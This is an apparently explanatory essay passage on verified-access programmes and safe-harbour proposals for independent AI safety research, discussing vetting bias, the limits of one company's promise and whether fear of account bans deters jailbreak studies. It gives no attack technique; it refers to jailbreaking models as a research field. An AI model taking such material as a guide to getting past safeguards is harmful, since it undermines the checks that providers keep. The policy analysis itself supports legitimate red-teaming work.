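Attackers can claim to be researchers. Identity checks in verified access programmes discourage some of them and help the provider trace the rest, but they don't show what an applicant plans to do. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry. This is more useful because few criminals have years of recorded vulnerability reports, but it shuts out honest beginners, who have no record yet.

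Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour doesn't help impostors, because its protection depends on how a person behaved, which can be checked afterwards. An attacker who stole data or never reported the flaw would lose the protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, since a company can wait before suing, but less so for bans, because the provider may need to suspend a suspicious account before it can check the research claim.

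### Who gets through the vetting

Large companies find it easier to get verified access. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the partners. Large companies have compliance departments that can produce certificates and background checks, while a freelancer may have only a good reputation. Longpre and colleagues also mention a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improves one's chances of joining its research programmes.

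Nationality and location can also affect access. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It also considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, so a careful researcher could be refused because the government where they live is intrusive.

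Providers can fairly answer that the risk is real and that the programmes are open to small applicants. Open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can join the lower tiers, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. But neither company publishes how many people it rejects or where they live, so outsiders can't tell how often qualified freelancers are rejected.

A safe harbour treats researchers more equally than verified access does, because they don't have to apply for it. It still can't help people in countries where the provider offers no accounts.

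Vetting also lets providers choose their own critics. This is a minor problem when a bank wants help with its firewall, since the bank's findings won't embarrass OpenAI, but a serious one when someone wants to show that a model's safeguards don't work. Longpre and colleagues would make companies promise not to restrict research for being against their interests, and would let universities and nonprofits choose the researchers. They concede that a company could still pick only a few friendly partners or exclude its harshest critics. Publishing the outcomes of appeals would make that easier to notice, because outsiders could see whether a company kept rejecting its critics.

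### The limits of one company's promise

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a researcher finds a jailbreak with OpenAI's permission and then tries it on Claude, Anthropic can still ban them. If the test produces text from a copyrighted book, the publisher can still sue. The proposal partly addresses the second problem by having the company publicly confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else takes legal action. A court might consider that, but wouldn't have to accept it.

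Companies can also change their policies. A researcher might lose protection halfway through a year-long study, so a safe harbour should at least cover work that began before the change. Legislation would be more durable and could bind every large provider, but it would need a definition of good-faith research that fits both a jailbreak and a biology experiment. Companies could more easily write definitions for their own products.

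### Does fear of a ban deter research?

Researchers say that fear of a ban affects their work. Longpre et al. collected observations from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, studied milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared sensitive findings with only a few close contacts. Losing an account can also hurt a researcher's other projects, which may need the same model.

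This testimony is credible evidence of what those people feared, but it doesn't show how much research was lost. Longpre and colleagues point out that their sample is skewed because it includes people who chose to do safety research and excludes those deterred by the risk. The size of the excluded group is unknown. The participants in the discussions also wanted companies to change their policies.

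They cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear of a lawsuit. This is closer to a measured effect because these researchers say they gave up actual projects. But unlike a lawsuit, a ban usually can't ruin someone financially, so the number doesn't apply to bans on AI accounts.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of a ban doesn't always deter researchers. Longpre and colleagues list dozens of published studies of jailbreaks and other weaknesses, many of them on models whose terms forbade the tests, and they describe OpenAI's enforcement against researchers as often lax. The rules clearly didn't stop the field, but they may have changed what people studied. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without risking a ban. That preference might reflect fear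 of bans, but researchers also like such models because they can inspect the inner workings, so the choice of model alone doesn't show deterrence.

A better test would compare the number of safety studies on OpenAI's models with the number on Anthropic's, before and after OpenAI widened its safe harbour in 2024. A rise at OpenAI alone would suggest that fear had been holding researchers back, although a popular new model could produce the same rise. To help separate the two explanations, investigators could ask a random sample of AI researchers, including those who had never tested a commercial model, which projects they had dropped and why.
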